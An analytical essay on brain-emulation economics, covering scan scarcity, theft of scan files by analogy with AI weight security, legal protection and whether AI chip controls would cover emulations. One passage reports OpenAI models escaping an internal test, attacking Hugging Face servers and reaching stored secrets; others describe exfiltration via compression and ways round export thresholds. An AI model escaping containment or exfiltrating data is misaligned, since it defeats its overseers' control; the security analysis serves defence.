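Sandberg's model counts scanning as available once someone can scan a single human brain. It doesn't include a budget for scanning, which he names as a possible improvement, or the number of brains laboratories could scan each year. The 8% is therefore the share of runs in which the ability to scan one brain is the last requirement to be met. It doesn't measure the chance that scans will be scarce, since they could be scarce in all 100,000 runs.

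The 8% is low partly because of Sandberg's other inputs. Work on scanning and neuroscience begins on the same day, and he made the time for neuroscience three times as variable as the time for scanning. Scanning can finish last only if neuroscience goes quickly and the hardware is ready too.

Sandberg says that when scanning is the last technology to arrive, a few brains may serve as templates for many emulations. At the scanning speeds that now seem possible, this may also happen when another technology arrives last. Suppose the neuron model comes last and laboratories own 1,000 light-sheet microscopes when it starts working. At best, they could scan one person every 16 years. By then, the hardware might be able to run thousands of emulations, and nearly all of them would have to be copies of the same person.

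### Which shortages money could end

A shortage of scanners should be easier to end than a gap in neuroscience, because extra funding can supply microscopes and chips more readily than it can produce understanding. But that funding has to come from somewhere, and Sandberg and Bostrom sort the necessary technologies by who already pays for them. Businesses and consumers pay for better computers for other purposes, and for the games and medical simulations that could give an emulation a body and surroundings. Microscopy and image processing depend on research grants and small markets. Hardly anyone outside brain emulation needs to process huge numbers of tissue blocks or scan whole brains in bulk, so their roadmap lists these among the areas that most need support and are hardest to forecast.

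Scanning capacity will therefore probably be small when the first emulation runs, whichever input comes last. A company has little reason to buy 16,000 microscopes before anyone has shown that a scan can become a working mind. Sandberg and Bostrom expect major investors to wait for solid demonstrations of the key technologies and a plausible route to profit. They also think a firm is unlikely to invest unless it can own what it develops. If investors commit large sums only after researchers have solved the scientific problems, the money will go toward expanding methods that already work. The shortage of scanners would then be worst just after the first success and would ease as factories delivered more.

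More money does less to close the gaps in neuroscience, because much of the work has to happen in sequence. Sandberg (2010) argues in *Why early singularities are softer* that 10,000 people working on artificial intelligence (AI) software for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten, because nobody can design the next experiment until the last one has finished. The neuron model has the same problem, since researchers have to test each version before they know what to record next.

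### When the missing part is software

The 2010 post summarises a talk based on *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010). Shulman and Sandberg examined a popular argument that cheap processing power would lead to human-level AI within a few decades, and asked what would follow if hardware was not the real obstacle.

If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep improving past the necessary level while programmers search for the missing ideas. When they find them, there will already be enough spare computing power to run many copies immediately, which is called a "hardware overhang". The later the breakthrough comes, the larger the overhang will be. Sandberg concludes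 that it is hard to argue consistently that human-level AI will arrive both late and gradually.

In *Why early singularities are softer*, he adds that the same applies to brain emulation if neuroscience is what delays it. He therefore sees some value in working harder on scanning and neuroscience now, so that emulation arrives while hardware still limits the number of copies.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the chips in an overhang may all be in use already. An emulation project would have to outbid AI companies for them, so the size of the first population would depend on what its copies could earn, or on what somebody would pay to keep them running. If the copies earned less than AI systems on the same chips, the population might be small even with a large overhang.

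Hanson expected emulations to spread very quickly for a related reason. In *Why age of em will happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he calls emulation an "all-or-nothing tech", meaning that part of an emulated brain is of little use but a complete one can replace a worker in almost any job. He therefore predicts that emulations will displace most human workers over a short period, provided they have a large hardware advantage over humans, but at $40,000 an hour they would have a large disadvantage.

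### From the first copy to a large population

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson describes a slower start. Dozens of groups try to make an emulation once a 1% chance of success costs less than $1 billion. The winner first makes its emulation as accurate as it can afford, then looks for ways to run it more cheaply. Hanson expects early, easy savings to cut the running cost by several orders of magnitude. Sales begin when that cost is well below the pay in some profession whose members are available to scan. He thinks the leader would be at most about a year ahead of its rivals.

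Shulman replied that the leader would have a better use for cheap emulations than selling them. Once a copy of one of its engineers costs less than the engineer's salary, the project can hire copies to improve the emulation software. He writes this as

ds/dt = h × e(s)

where s is the total number of researcher-years spent on improving emulations, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. As s rises, the software improves and e rises too, so the same hardware runs more researchers. With enough hardware, each improvement could arrive faster than the last. With too little, the researchers would use up the easy improvements and progress would slow.

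Based on today's numbers, the first emulations would fall in the second group. A project with 1% of the world's AI chips could run 22 emulated researchers at human speed if each needed 20,000 chips. Shulman assumes the project already employs thousands of people, so 22 more would hardly matter. The software would have to become about 90 times as efficient before the emulations matched a human staff of 2,000.

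Shulman also expects that a government could run "many millions" of copies as soon as an emulation costs less than a highly paid worker. That number seems too high for the present stock of chips. Renting all 44 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour would cost $88 million an hour. If an emulation cost $200 an hour, the same as a senior professional, that sum would pay for 440,000 copies, and no government has all the chips. Running millions would take far more chips or a further fall in costs. Even a few hundred thousand copies appearing at once could still have serious political consequences.

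The enormous populations in Hanson's other work belong to a later period. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) describes trillions of copies of a few hundred people, but Hanson says he is deliberately leaving out the transition. So many copies would need much more hardware than would be spare on the first day. He expects it to come from factories that can make hardware for new workers as readily as they make machines, perhaps doubling the economy every month or week.

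### The price of a scan in years of running

Running one copy on 20,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $350 million a year, which can be compared with the cost of a scan. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were enough, which seems unlikely for an emulation, one copy would need about 15 chips and cost about $263,000 a year.

| Cost of the scan | Copy-years it would pay for at 20,000 chips | At 15 chips |
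|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (a low estimate with reusable microscopes) | 3 | 3,800 |
| $4 billion (the price of 16,000 light-sheet microscopes) | 11 | 15,000 |
| $100 billion (Schons's figure for the first human wiring map at current equipment costs) | 285 | 380,000 |

If each copy needed 20,000 chips, a company running a thousand copies of the engineer would spend enough on hardware in four days to match the cost of a $4 billion scan. It would match the cost of even the $100 billion scan within 15 weeks. Someone who wanted only one copy of herself would have to run it for 11 years before she had spent more on hardware than on the $4 billion scan.

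At these prices, scans and hardware would both be extremely expensive, and anyone who ran many copies would soon spend more on hardware than on scans. This differs from the usual picture of emulation, in which scans are few and precious and hardware is almost free. The company would also have a strong reason to scan more people. Its thousand copies would cost $350 billion a year, so a new template that got just over 1% more work out of the same chips would repay a $4 billion scan within a year, as long as the copies' work was worth what it cost.

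With 15 chips per copy, the usual picture is roughly right. Running a thousand copies would take 15 years to cost as much as the scan. An employer would therefore pay to scan someone else only if it expected a huge improvement or planned to run a huge number of copies.

Falling hardware prices would move the first case towards the second. If running costs fell 200-fold, to $200 an hour, a $4 billion scan would cost as much as running one copy for 2,300 years. Cheaper microscopes would slow that shift, but laboratories would still need thousands of them and a large staff for each brain. If neuroscience took a long time to make scans usable, hardware would therefore be more plentiful by then, and scans would be more expensive relative to it.

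## How long a scan stays scarce once it can be copied

Spreading the cost of a scan over many copies works only while the owner can stop other people from using the file. At the disk prices Collins and colleagues used, the disks to hold a duplicate of the engineer's scan file would cost about $22,000, compared with $1 billion or more for the scan. Copying the file would not change the original, so the owner might not notice.

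Unlike a microscope or a chip, a scan file is what economists call a non-rival good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Any number of data centres could start copies from it at once, and its owner can exclude others only through secrecy, law or technical locks. In 1994 Hanson compared emulations with software and expected sellers to charge well above the cost of one more copy, to recover what they had spent on training the first. Some families of copies might also decide centrally how many to make, so that no single copy was free to make more. A leak would undermine both the pricing and the limit on copying.

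### Three kinds of data

The raw images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up about 10²¹ bytes. Sandberg and Bostrom give the same figure for a compressed electron microscope map of the whole brain. The processed scan file is far smaller. Describing 170 trillion synapses at about 100 bits each takes about 2 petabytes, and the settings of individual neurons add only about 11 terabytes. The state of a running copy, which also includes the quantities that change as the emulation thinks and learns, takes 3 to 5 petabytes.

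Sending the processed file, which is about 2 petabytes, over a 10-gigabit-per-second network line would take about 18 days. The raw images are 500,000 times larger. For comparison, the weights of leading AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) take up terabytes, according to RAND (2024), an American research institute.

| What a thief might take | Size | Time over a 10-gigabit line | Cost of disks to hold it |
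|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 10²¹ bytes | 25,000 years | $11 billion |
| Raw images, compressed 100-fold | 10¹⁹ bytes | 250 years | $110 million |
| Running state of one copy | 3–5 petabytes | 28–46 days | $34,000–56,000 |
| Processed scan file | 2 petabytes | 18 days | $22,000 |
| Weights of an AI model | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | $22 |

An insider could take a copy of the scan without using the network. The processed file would fit on about 70 disks of 30 terabytes each, and the disks would fit in the back of a car.

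Hardly anyone could steal the raw images, so their owner has a lasting advantage over a thief who has only the processed file. If a better neuron model needed detail that the first round of processing had discarded, the owner could extract it from the images, but the thief could not. Keeping the images is expensive, though, and an owner who deleted them to save money would lose this advantage.

The transfer times will also shrink. Human emulation is at least two decades away on Schons's optimistic forecast. If ordinary lines became ten times faster each decade, the 18-day transfer would take a little over four hours after two decades.

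### What has happened to AI models

Hanson warned that piracy could be a serious danger to emulations. Criminals could make millions more copies from a single stolen one and torture them into secret slave labour. He thought emulations might be somewhat paranoid as a result. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct if anyone breaks in, and avoid travelling as data unless they had strong encryption.

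Millions of hidden copies seem unlikely while each needs around 20,000 chips to run, but someone could do a great deal of harm with a single pirated file. Hanson notes that torturing an upload need not leave physical evidence, and a captor who wanted the engineer's passwords could restart her from the same saved state after every failed attempt.

No human scan file exists yet, so the closest present case is the theft of AI model weights, which are also expensive to produce and easy to copy. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to obtain the weights, including bribery, extortion, military takeover and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It defined five levels of security. The first can stop amateurs, the third can stop organised criminals and many insiders, and the fifth is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable governments.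 In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against those governments, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of AI models that were among the most capable of their time. Neither leak required a sophisticated break-in. Meta gave its Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted it publicly about a week later. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a Mistral model.

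Security has improved since, but not to the highest level. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading laboratories are finishing the second level and moving towards the third. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe what the fifth level would require and aim to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. That is about the price of the cheapest scan, so a government that is skilled at espionage but lacks the microscopes to make a scan might prefer to steal one.

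Software under guard can also break out by itself, as AI systems have shown. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. An emulated security engineer would have similar opportunities to escape and possibly better reasons to do so.

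Other incidents may have gone unreported. KQED noted in its coverage of the July attack that no law in force required AI developers to disclose such failures publicly. The small number of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that weights are safe.

### Which route would be fastest

Employers could bypass the owner of the engineer's file in several ways. The times below are rough judgements for a rival that already has a neuron model and enough chips.

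| Route | Plausible time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed file escapes | Weeks to a year after the first licence | How many operators and employees can reach it |
| A government or an insider steals the file | One month to two years | Getting in, more than copying |
| A copy leaves by choice | Months or years, if ever | Finding someone to run her elsewhere |
| A rival retrains another template | Seven months to three years | Three years of study, at one to five times human speed |
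| A rival scans somebody new | One year to several | Building a fleet, then a year of imaging with 16,000 microscopes |

A licensed file would probably leak first, judging by both AI leaks. Every licence adds another data centre and group of employees that the owner has to trust. An owner could avoid this by running every copy in-house, but would then have to find all the hardware and customers alone.

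A leaked scan would spread less widely than Llama did, however. Hobbyists could run the smaller versions of Llama at home, but only someone with a large data centre could use the engineer's file. Theft might spread the file even less, because a government that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to steal it would have good reason to keep it secret. In that case, only the government and the original holder would have it.

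A copy who wanted to leave could send her running state over a 10-gigabit line, which would take four to seven weeks. She could instead send the template, but the person who woke up elsewhere would remember nothing since the scan. Either way she would need a host with thousands of free chips, so her best chance might be a rival company that wanted to hire her.

The last two routes are slower but legal. The first scan destroyed the engineer's brain, so a second scanner could only produce someone else to do her job. Employers might not mind, since Hanson estimates that the second-best person in the world is only about 3% less productive than the best.

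A rival that already had a scan of someone else might find it quicker to teach that emulation the first person's trade than to scan a new person. Three years of study would take about seven months at five times human speed and cost roughly $200 million. At human speed, it would take the full three years and cost about $1 billion.

A rival can make a secret less valuable by offering something nearly as good, even without learning the secret. The market for AI models offers a parallel. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say China's use of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is closing its gap with the United States.

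### Slowing the thief down

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The limit was one of more than 100 controls, which were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than governments. Another control requires two people to authorise access. Thiergart and colleagues propose enforcing this kind of limit in hardware, on a network with no outside connections. They point out that this works only if the protected file is much larger than the output that has to leave the network.

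A scan file meets that condition better than an AI model does. Suppose each copy of the engineer sends out a continuous video call at 5 megabits per second, and a thief can hide stolen data in 1% of it. Stealing the file would take about 10,000 years through one copy's calls, or about ten years through the calls of 1,000 copies in a data centre.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, show how a thief might get round such limits. They shrank a small language model 16-fold with little loss of ability, and think up to 100-fold compression may be possible. Such compression could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days. The compressed model must be retrained before use, which is inconvenient for ordinary users but acceptable to a thief.

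This method would probably work less well on a brain. A thief can repair a damaged language model by training it on more text, but there is no record of the engineer's childhood to retrain her on. Someone who cared only about her work might accept the damage and delete half her synapses, which would roughly halve the transfer time.

Brown and colleagues also give a simple formula for the risk of discovery. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the chance of finishing a T-day transfer undetected is (1 − p)ᵀ. At 5% a day, a thief who needed 18 days would succeed about 39% of the time. Slowing the line to 1 gigabit would stretch the transfer to 185 days and reduce that chance to less than one in 10,000. These defenses would not stop an employee from carrying the data out on disks.

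### Encrypting, splitting or withholding the file

Encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent, but ordinary chips have to decrypt the data before they can compute with it. Mathematical techniques for computing on encrypted data typically slow the work at least a thousandfold, which would be impractical for an emulation that already needs 20,000 chips.

The practical alternative is confidential computing, which decrypts the data only inside a protected part of the hardware, where even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. RAND recommends it for protecting model weights. But Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in current products. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and manufacturers do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks.

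An emulation's size would also help protect it from theft. Its state would be spread over about 20,000 chips, so a thief who forced one open would get only about a 20,000th of a brain. A leading AI model, by comparison, may run on only 8 to 16 chips. A thief would do better to steal the encryption keys or tamper with the software that all the chips run.

The investor who owns the engineer's file would have to protect it from the cloud company as well as outsiders, and people with physical access to the machines would be the hardest to keep out. AI developers have the same problem. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its weights, but probably can't. The post infers this from published commitments and does not report a theft.

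Splitting the file protects it well while nobody is running it. The owner could encrypt it and divide the key among five trustees, any three of whom could unlock it together. To run a copy, though, the operator has to bring all the pieces together, and the parts of the emulated brain can be no more than about 30 kilometres apart, or signals between them would take too long. Two companies in the same city might each run half of the emulation so that neither held the whole file, but nobody has tried anything like this.

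The owner could also sell only the engineer's services and never license the file, so customers would see her work without holding the data. This keeps the file private only if the service does not reveal too much. AI companies already sell services this way, and rivals respond by distillation, training their own models to imitate the answers. In October 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move a model's records of its reasoning to another model, which could make distillation cheaper.

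An emulation would reveal much less per dollar. Someone speaking without a break produces about 9,000 words an hour, so at $40,000 an hour the engineer's words would cost over $4 each. A billion of them would cost about $4.4 billion, slightly more than scanning somebody else with a new fleet of microscopes. But a customer that employed a thousand copies could collect a billion words in less than a week as a by-product of their work. A model trained on those words might do much of her job, though it would only simulate her.

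If a file did leak, a hidden watermark could show which licensee it came from. Brown and colleagues found that such watermarks required few resources and were fairly robust in AI models. The owner of a scan could slightly alter a different set of synapses in each licensee's file without noticeably changing the engineer. The watermark would have to survive her learning, which also changes synapses. It would help the owner in court but would not remove the duplicate.

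### What the law would protect

No court has ruled on a human scan file, so existing law gives only a rough idea of how judges might treat one.

Copyright seems poorly suited to protecting a scan. American law lets anyone copy facts, however much work went into collecting them, and the wiring of the engineer's brain is a fact that no author composed. Copyright would cover the software that runs her. The European Union separately protects databases that took substantial investment to assemble. This protection lasts 15 years and might cover a scan file, but the United States has no equivalent.

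Trade secret law fits better. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner could sue the thief and anyone who knowingly used the stolen file. Rivals are normally allowed to discover the same information for themselves, but they could not rescan a brain that no longer exists. But protection ends once the information becomes generally known, so it would fail after a public leak like the leak of Llama.

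Scanning kills the subject, which leaves a gap in privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to the dead, although member states can make their own rules for dead people's data. American health privacy rules apply for 50 years after death, but they mainly bind healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so an investor or a cloud company might fall outside them.

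Laws on human tissue would apply more to scanning a brain than to copying the resulting file. In England, the Human Tissue Act requires consent to keep and use parts of a dead person's body for research. It regulates the tissue itself, so it would probably not cover copies of the data. People also do not always own what others make from their tissue. In 1990, the Supreme Court of California ruled that a patient, John Moore, did not own the cells that his doctors had turned into a commercial product, though it let him sue them for not telling him about their financial interest.

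All of this treats the engineer as information. If the law recognised her copies as people, the rules against kidnapping and forced labour would protect them much better than copyright could, and would also restrict the file's original owner. Hanson argued in 1994 that treating uploads "as just software someone owns" might be especially unwise, because segregated and enslaved groups are more likely to rebel.

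### How templates age

The knowledge in the engineer's scan goes out of date, even though the stored file does not decay. A copy started 20 years after the scan would know nothing of the engineering done since. The owner could pay for one copy to catch up and then save her as the new template, so that every later copy would start with the new knowledge.

Each update would make the template older in subjective time. Hanson thought uploads might go mad or become less able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. Employers would then have to train copies from backups saved before that age. Nobody knows what that age would be. People learn more slowly as they get older, but part of that comes from physical decline, which an emulation would not have to reproduce.

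Suppose the engineer has 40 good years of learning left when she is scanned. If keeping up takes one year of study in every four calendar years, her line of templates would last 160 years. If her field changes so fast that she has to study all the time, it would last only 40 years. In that case, an economy that relied on a thousand templates would need 25 new scans a year to replace them, while 160,000 microscopes could produce at most 10.

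Owners would probably put off replacing a template for as long as they could. A year of study at human speed costs about $350 million and a new scan costs $4 billion, so teaching an old template is cheaper until it is about 11 years behind. Cheaper hardware would lengthen that period. Ageing therefore creates a steady but slow need for new scans, which would do little to keep scans valuable in the first decades.

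A thief would also gain less because the stolen scan would go out of date. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call the time a secret gives its holder an advantage its "shelf life". The thief would have the engineer as she was on the day of the theft, and would have to pay to retrain her or steal her again. But if the owner had stopped updating her, the thief's copy would be as current as the owner's.

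### If the neuron model stays secret

A stolen scan file is useless without a neuron model, so an owner who kept the model secret could lose the file and still have the only working copies. In this respect, a scan file without a neuron model is more like an AI training technique than an AI model's weights. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a thief can use stolen weights at once but still needs chips, data and skilled people to use a stolen technique.

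However, they also find that small, simple secrets are usually harder to protect than large ones, and the neuron model would probably be much smaller than the scan. If it were 100 gigabytes, it would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second line in 80 seconds. Every data centre that ran copies would also need the model, so a thief who got inside could expect to find it with the scan.

Secrecy would work best if the file leaked from somewhere that had never run it, such as a scanning laboratory or an archive. Even then, the file would stay usable for decades, so the thief could wait in case another group published a suitable model.

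### People who want to be scanned themselves

None of the routes in the table helps someone who wants their own mind to survive. Sandberg and Bostrom list back-up copies and "digital immortality" among the reasons for pursuing emulation, and both require a scan of that person. If thieves put a thousand templates on the open market, employers might stop paying for new scans, but a dying person who hoped to wake up as an emulation would still need the microscopes.

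For her, scans would stay scarce until there were many more microscopes or each worked much faster. If a million people wanted to be scanned, a fleet that scanned ten a year would take 100,000 years to scan them all. If employers dropped out, the queue would be only slightly shorter.

Once she had been scanned, her interests would differ from an investor's. She would have no reason to license her file, and she would want to keep it off the network because a stranger who stole a copy would control somebody with all her memories. But she would want at least one duplicate stored elsewhere in case of fire.

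## Whether controls on AI chips would work on emulation hardware

A thief who copied the engineer's scan file would still need chips to run her. Governments already restrict who can buy or rent the most advanced AI chips, and supporters of compute governance (regulating AI through the chips it runs on) consider it a practical way to control software that anyone can copy. Whether it would work on emulations depends mostly on how many chips each one needs, because few people could hide 20,000 chips, but fifteen would fit in a cupboard. The chip rules in force in late 2026 also rely on measurements that were suited to AI models and are often poorly suited to brain emulations.

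### The argument for governing chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that four properties make chips easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished AI models. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and use a lot of power. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. The industry is also highly concentrated, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most advanced AI chips and depends on ASML's machines.

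Software is much harder to control than chips. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method, and a leaked brain scan file would probably be just as hard to recall.

To show how visible a large cluster is, Sastry and colleagues calculate the power needs of one that Amazon had announced, with 20,000 H100s. The chips would draw over 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage or networking. The middle estimate for a single emulation is also 20,000 H100s. If Carlsmith's much lower figure were enough, an emulation would need fifteen chips, which would draw about 19 kilowatts, as much as roughly sixteen American homes.

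Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, however. An average site among the 60 largest has about 200,000 H100-equivalents, so one emulation would use only a tenth of it. A regulator could find the building in satellite images but would need the owner's help to find the emulation.

AI models are easiest to detect during training. Sastry and colleagues recommend regulating development partly because a single copy of a finished model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips, which makes individual copies very hard to find. An emulation that needed 20,000 chips would instead be easiest to detect while running, so a regulator who missed its creation could still find it later. An emulation that ran on fifteen chips would be as hard to find as a copy of an AI model.

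Excludability holds at either size once a regulator knows where the chips are. Quantifiability is less certain, because the regulator can work out the number of emulations from the number of chips only if it knows how much memory each emulation needs. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. An emulation with a state of 3.5 petabytes would fill 44,000 H100s but only 25,000 H200s.

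The chip industry's concentration would help regulators most if emulations needed the same fast memory as AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of that memory, so a regulator trying to track emulations might learn more from their sales records than from Nvidia's.

### Export controls

American export rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Since 2023, the strictest category of control has started at 4,800.

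The H100's high score under the chip controls comes from its matrix circuits, which a brain simulation can't use. Its ordinary circuits alone would score only about 2,100. A company could therefore leave out the matrix circuits and build an emulation chip that has all of the H100's useful speed and memory but scores well below the control threshold of 4,800. A second test, which divides the score by the chip's area, might still cover the chip if it was small.

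Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers by cutting the matrix speed to about 15% of the H100's, but gave it 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. An emulation with a state of 2 petabytes would need about 21,000 H20s or 25,000 H100s. Both clusters would run the same emulation, but the H20 cluster would have only an eighth of the H100 cluster's total processing performance (TPP).

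A memory-based rule would suit emulations better, since Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. The US government set a precedent in April 2025, when it began to require licences for selling China the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, although it let H20 sales resume a few months later.

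Customers who can't import chips can rent them abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule meant to stop restricted companies from getting round the controls this way (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, including those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

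The limit of twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A data centre that ran one emulation on 20,000 H100s for a Chinese company would use about 26 times the limit. Splitting the emulation between two sites would not help, because the rule adds up the compute of linked data centres. The operator also could not import the chips for another purpose and switch to emulation later without a licence. But if each emulation needed only fifteen H100s, the data centre could run 50 of them for the same company without reaching the limit.

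It is less clear whether the rule would apply if a Chinese company hired the emulated engineer for her work but had no direct access to the chips. The rule covers compute provided "to or for" a restricted company, which could include the chips she runs on. No court or regulator has had to decide whether it does.

The rule depends on who the customer is, and would apply equally to chips running emulations, chatbots or weather forecasts. An American company could run a thousand copies of the engineer on chips in Virginia without an export licence.

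Enforcement of controls on AI chips has been patchy. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip had as much memory as an H100, together they could hold between 7 and 36 emulations. In practice they would probably hold fewer, because each emulation needs thousands of chips close together on a fast network. Small batches of smuggled chips can supply companies that run AI models, but someone would have to gather a great many batches to run an emulation of one engineer.

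Officials have also disagreed about what the rules already covered. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the government confirmed in May that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences, after a possible 18-month gap in which they may have bought Nvidia's newest chips without them. Trump administration officials dispute that the gap existed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore. The November rule added licence requirements in Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion.

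### Reporting and customer checks

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Twenty thousand H100s fall short of that threshold even at their fastest arithmetic, so a company could have used them to run one emulation without filing a report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

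Cloud companies could instead identify their customers and report heavy use, as Sastry and colleagues propose. They note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large AI models, and rent much of that capacity to others. A customer who ran one copy of the engineer on 20,000 chips would pay about $350 million a year, so the cloud company would know who that customer was. If the copy needed only fifteen chips, the bill would be about $263,000, and the customer would be one of thousands with bills that size.

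The November rule gives data-centre operators a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, but much less reason to ask what they are running.

### Thresholds on training

Several laws give AI developers extra duties based on the number of operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

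An emulation has no training run. An engineer learns her trade over several decades in her own brain, and a scan copies the result. A limit on training compute, applied literally, would count her emulation as having used none.

A regulator could instead count the operations an emulation uses while running. With event-driven simulation, a 20,000-chip emulation would use between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. The table compares this with a 15-chip emulation that uses 10¹⁵.

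| Rule | Threshold | One emulation on 20,000 H100s | One emulation on 15 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 26 times the limit | A fiftieth of the limit |
| US cluster reporting, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁰ operations per second | Below the threshold | Far below it |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations | No training; 4 to 13 months of running | No training; about 320 years of running |
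| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ training operations | No training; 3 to 11 years of running | No training; about 3,200 years of running |

Counting running time toward the European threshold would produce odd results. One copy would pass it some time in her first 13 months, though she would be no more dangerous than the week before. A thousand copies running at once would together pass it in three to nine hours.

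Training thresholds might still apply to two related activities. Researchers would have to train the neuron model if they built it by machine learning, as Kording and colleagues propose, but nobody knows how much compute that would take. Training a compact network to imitate the emulated engineer would also count, and that network would be a more sensible target for a law about capable AI systems than the engineer herself.

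### Limits built into chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to be able to check that advanced chips have not gone anywhere prohibited. The Commerce Department could choose inspections, company statements or signals from the chips as the method. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that they could do it. Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

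In November 2026, Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of its annual defence legislation. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Exporters would have up to a year to add the first security measures, and stronger ones might take about four years. The bill also calls for "periodic" inspections, which Rehman says should be surprise visits because someone breaking the rules could move the chips if they had advance notice. Someone running an emulation on 20,000 chips would have to move about 2,500 servers before each visit, while the chips for a 15-chip emulation would fit in a van.

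Tracking a chip's location does not show what it is computing. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses location checks as a way to enforce export controls. For an emulation, these checks would mainly help show that thousands of chips were in the same place.

Sastry and colleagues also list ways to limit what chips can do, such as restricting communication between them so that nobody can join a large number into a single training cluster. A bandwidth limit strict enough to cripple AI training might still let an emulation run. If 20,000 chips run one brain emulation and each neuron fires once a second, each chip sends about 4.3 million spikes per second. Sending each spike to 100 other chips in an 8-byte message would take about 3.4 gigabytes per second, less than a tenth of what a typical network connection for an H100 can carry.

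Delaying messages between chips would probably work better. A millisecond is ten steps of the simulation at human speed, so if every message arrived that late, the emulated engineer might have to run at about a tenth of human speed, unless her operator could place neurons joined by the fastest connections on the same chip. Nobody has tried this on a network of that size.

Another option is a chip that stops working unless a regulator remotely renews its licence. Switching off even a small fraction of the chips would halt a large emulation, because each chip holds a different piece of the brain. An AI company that lost the same number of chips would lose only some of the running copies of its model. A sudden shutdown would also erase everything the emulated person had experienced since their last saved state, so a humane version of this control would have to give enough warning to save their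 current state.

### Hardware outside the rules

An operator willing to run the engineer slowly might be able to use ordinary servers instead of AI chips, and rules for AI chips would not cover those servers. About 2,500 of them with two terabytes of memory each could hold a 5-petabyte state. If each server did 10 trillion operations per second, the engineer would run at between a twelfth and a fortieth of human speed, or slower if fetching scattered data delayed the servers.

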